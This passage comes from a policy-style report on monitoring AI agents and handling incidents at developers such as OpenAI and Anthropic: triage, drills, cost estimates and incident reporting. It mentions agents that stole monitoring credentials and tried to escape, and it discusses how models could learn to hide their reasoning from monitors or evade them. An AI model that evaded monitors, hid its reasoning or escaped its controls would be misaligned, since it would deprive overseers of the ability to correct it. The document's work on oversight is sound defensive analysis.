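Every serious alert should have a named owner, a deadline and a second person who takes over if the owner doesn't respond. OpenAI staff saw the warnings in May and June, but no action followed. The company has since introduced round-the-clock paging and the 30-minute rule, and paged staff can now end the experiments involved. In August, it was still working out which teams must respond to each kind of incident and who may decide to isolate systems or restart work.

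Reviewers can meet a deadline and still dismiss an alert too hastily. Whoever closes an alert should record the reason, and a second person should review any dismissal of a possible escape. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings about faulty training environments after its reviewers wrongly dismissed some.

Some alerts should stop the activity before anyone reads them. In its internal hacking evaluations, Anthropic now runs a classifier that checks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside organizations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to use monitors that end any exercise in which the model exceeds its limits. A false alarm in a test usually wastes one run, so automatic stopping is easier to justify there than in a customer's product.

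Sidhu and colleagues recommend that developers set targets for the average time to detection, with consequences such as an outside audit for missing them. An average can be misleading on its own. If a developer detects nine incidents after one hour each and a tenth after nine days, the average is 22.5 hours, although no incident took close to that long to detect. The developer should also publish the median and the longest delay. These figures all exclude undetected incidents, so the developer needs to run drills as well.

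Unannounced drills should simulate incidents from the first signal to the halt, and an outsider should choose when they happen. OpenAI is adding decoys that raise an alert if an agent touches them, and automated probes that check whether controls work. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Drills would also test whether staff respond, which these other measures do not.

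A few successful drills prove little. If the true chance of failure is q, the chance of passing n independent drills in a row is:

(1 − q)^n

If the monitoring fails each drill with probability q, independently of the others, it passes n drills in a row with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a cautious upper limit for q. After 10 successes out of 10, the failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, and after 30 out of 30 it could be nearly 10 percent. Reaching 30 drills would take two and a half years at one a month, or about seven months at one a week. The limit applies only to incidents like those in the drills.

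### Telling victims and authorities

Each developer should have a contact that potential victims can reach at any hour, and a way for the developer and victims to compare evidence privately. In July, Hugging Face could have sent major AI developers fingerprints of the stolen credentials without revealing the credentials. OpenAI could then have searched its storage for matches and might have connected the two investigations days sooner.

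Gekker and colleagues propose a permanent organization for this kind of exchange, modelled on the information sharing and analysis centres in finance, energy and healthcare. It could collect reports of incidents and near misses, remove sensitive details and warn other companies. The specialists ranked information sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

The organization could use STIX, an existing standard for describing cyber threats, and TAXII, a protocol for exchanging those descriptions. Gekker and colleagues recommend extending both to cover attacks on model weights, training systems and the machines that run models. Companies would also need legal clarity, because competition law, liability and contracts can discourage them from sharing information.

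Some of the paper's authors could benefit from its recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and supplied the tests in which Claude attacked real companies. Another co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for agents. The authors disclose these interests and say that independent reviewers checked the paper for bias.

Ortega would give a government agency a larger role. It would receive reports within 24 hours, and could also coordinate emergency containment, examine the model and require all relevant developers to fix the weakness. He notes that customers and companies building on a model may also need a way to report incidents. Their reports could alert the agency to a problem that the developer had missed.

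Reports should include the dates when the incident began and when someone detected it. The European Commission's reporting template includes both, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Their own template also records whether each date is known, estimated or unknown, and links the first report to later corrections. With both dates, a regulator could measure the detection delay, which it must estimate from the filing date under the US state laws.

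### What is in force and what is promised

The table is based on the companies' statements up to the end of August 2026, the commentary on Anthropic's risk report, and the research proposals. A dash means these sources describe no such measure. The last column gives a possible way for an outsider to check each requirement with the developer's cooperation.

| Requirement | In force, by the companies' accounts | Promised or proposed | Outside check |
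|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | OpenAI: advanced training, evaluations and internal coding agents. Anthropic: most internal agent use | OpenAI: all work in which models have tools. Anthropic: controls to stop staff accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards | Compare tokens monitored with tokens processed |
| Independent records | Anthropic: wider monitoring of its machines | OpenAI: common baseline and more sensors | Ask for the network records of a random session |
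| Protected logs | – | Sidhu and colleagues: logs that reveal changes | Recalculate the fingerprints |
| Retention | – | Anthropic: 30 days for customers of its most capable models | Request a random session near the age limit |
| Linked sessions | Anthropic: comparison of requests over time | OpenAI: alerts for unauthorized coordination | Split a harmless test task among several accounts |
| Triage | OpenAI: round-the-clock paging. Anthropic: automatic stopping in internal hacking tests | OpenAI: severity levels, clear authority and automatic stopping if staff don't respond | Read the times and reasons on a random set of closed alerts |
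| Identification | OpenAI: no shared Artifactory login in new research work | Gekker and colleagues: permissions that outsiders can audit | Supply a network trace and ask which run produced it |
| Drills | Anthropic: outside attack on its monitoring | OpenAI: decoys and automated probes | Choose the time and type of a planted incident |
| Outside channel | – | Gekker and colleagues: a sharing organization. Ortega: notice to government within 24 hours | Call the emergency contact at a weekend |

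Most of these checks need access that outsiders don't have. Anthropic told Casar that its product safeguards would have prevented the three break-ins, and he replied that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. The company also removed details of weaknesses in its monitoring from the public risk report to keep them out of search engines and models' training data. That is a good reason not to publish the details, but an independent evaluator could still see them in confidence.

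### The cost of reading every transcript

The imaginary developer described earlier has one million sessions a day. Suppose that 950,000 are ordinary conversations of 10,000 tokens each and 50,000 are long agent sessions of 500,000 tokens each, for a total of 34.5 billion tokens. Suppose also that a cheap model reads every session and writes a 200-token verdict on each, and that it costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. These prices are round assumptions, not a particular company's current rates.

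A stronger model, which costs $10 per million tokens, then rereads the about 1,010 sessions that the first model flags. In the earlier two-stage example, about 14 hours of human checking remained each day. Five people could do this checking and also keep one person on duty at all times.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Cheap model reads every session once | $12.6 million |
| Cheap model writes its verdicts | $0.4 million |
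| Stronger model rereads flagged sessions, if all are long | $1.8 million |
| Five staff at $200,000 each | $1 million |
| Total | About $16 million |

Nearly three quarters of the tokens come from the 5 percent of sessions in which agents work for a long time, so skipping every ordinary conversation would save only about a quarter of the reading cost. A developer that runs the monitor on its own machines would probably pay less than the market price, while one that has to buy access would pay the full price.

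Without the stronger second model, staff would have to spend a total of 505 hours a day checking alerts. At $100 an hour, this would cost about $18 million a year, more than having the cheap model read everything.

Live monitoring can cost much more. If an agent takes 100 actions in a long session and the monitor rereads the whole transcript so far before each one, it reads about 50 times as much text as it would by reading the finished transcript once. Monitoring the long sessions this way would cost about $460 million a year. The developer could avoid most of that cost by having the monitor read only new material and a short summary of what came before, but the summary might leave out an early clue.

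Storage would add little to the cost if the developer kept only text. At roughly four bytes per token, a year of transcripts would take up about 50 terabytes and cost $1,000 a month to store, assuming a monthly price of $20 per terabyte. Images, files and telemetry need far more space. At the same price, storing the roughly 50 petabytes in OpenAI's wider review would cost $1 million a month.

Reading each long transcript once would cost about 50 cents, whereas Wijk and colleagues spent about $300 per transcript on their investigation. The cheap reading is only needed to find the few sessions that deserve closer study.

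The estimate also leaves out the cost of building the system. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If each engineer cost $400,000 a year and the work took three months, the total would be $15 million, though that would cover much more than monitoring.

### Objections to closer monitoring

Some customers pay for a service on the understanding that the provider won't keep their conversations. The security blogger doubts that highly regulated organizations will accept Anthropic's retention plan. Anthropic mainly argues that a provider can't recognize a campaign spread over many requests if it deletes each one. Customers also benefit when the provider notices that someone has stolen their key. As a compromise, the customer could keep the logs and search them when the provider reports a threat, but a customer that is misusing the model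 won't cooperate.

This objection barely applies to a developer's own evaluations, which usually involve no customer conversations. The developer could record those evaluations in full while keeping less data about the public. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting only necessary personal data and replacing names with codes where possible. They acknowledge that removing details can make an incident harder to reconstruct, and that attackers can sometimes identify people from supposedly anonymous records.

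Stored transcripts are also valuable to thieves because they may contain passwords, business secrets and personal confessions. The agents that attacked OpenAI on July 19 stole credentials for its monitoring tool. The developer should remove passwords automatically, restrict access and record every search. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to its model weights, and a similar rule could protect its logs. Some risk would remain, which is a reason to delete ordinary customer conversations on schedule.

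Smaller developers could struggle with the fixed costs. A developer with 10,000 sessions a day and the same mix of work would pay about $130,000 a year for the first model's reading and verdicts, but would still need about five people for round-the-clock cover. Several small companies could share an on-call service. Ortega's proposal would require little of providers whose systems pose no national security threat, and more as capabilities grow. That seems fairer than a rule based on company size, because a small company can also run a dangerous model.

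More monitoring will produce more alerts, and tired staff may ignore an important one. Sidhu and colleagues suggest combining duplicate alerts, sorting them by urgency and setting limits for both false alarms and missed incidents. Staff would review the settings regularly and after major changes to the system. Under their guidelines, no filter may hide severe alerts or new kinds of anomaly. These measures wouldn't fully solve the problem in the July case, where the first notes on the message board looked minor. A developer would also need to recheck some low-level alerts, especially when several come from related sessions.

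The hardest objection to answer is that monitoring may teach models to hide their reasoning. If training penalizes a model whenever a monitor finds misconduct in its written reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing about misconduct instead of stopping the misconduct. Anthropic tries to avoid training on this reasoning, but found that configuration errors had caused it to do so in a fraction of its runs. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and added technical measures to make the mistake less likely.

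Even a monitor that only stops a training task can encourage the model to evade it, because the model loses the reward for finishing. Anthropic says it modified its training classifier to avoid encouraging evasion, but does not explain how. A developer could discard flagged runs instead of counting them as failures. The model would then receive no direct penalty, but it would still learn only from runs the monitor had not flagged.

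OpenAI plans to make wider use of models that reward good conduct and discourage unsafe behaviour during training. If these reward models score a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, they could make OpenAI's monitors less reliable. Developers can limit this effect by keeping at least one monitor entirely separate from training and comparing its findings with network and host records. If the monitor reports less misconduct but the records show as many forbidden connections as before, the model has probably become harder to monitor without becoming safer.
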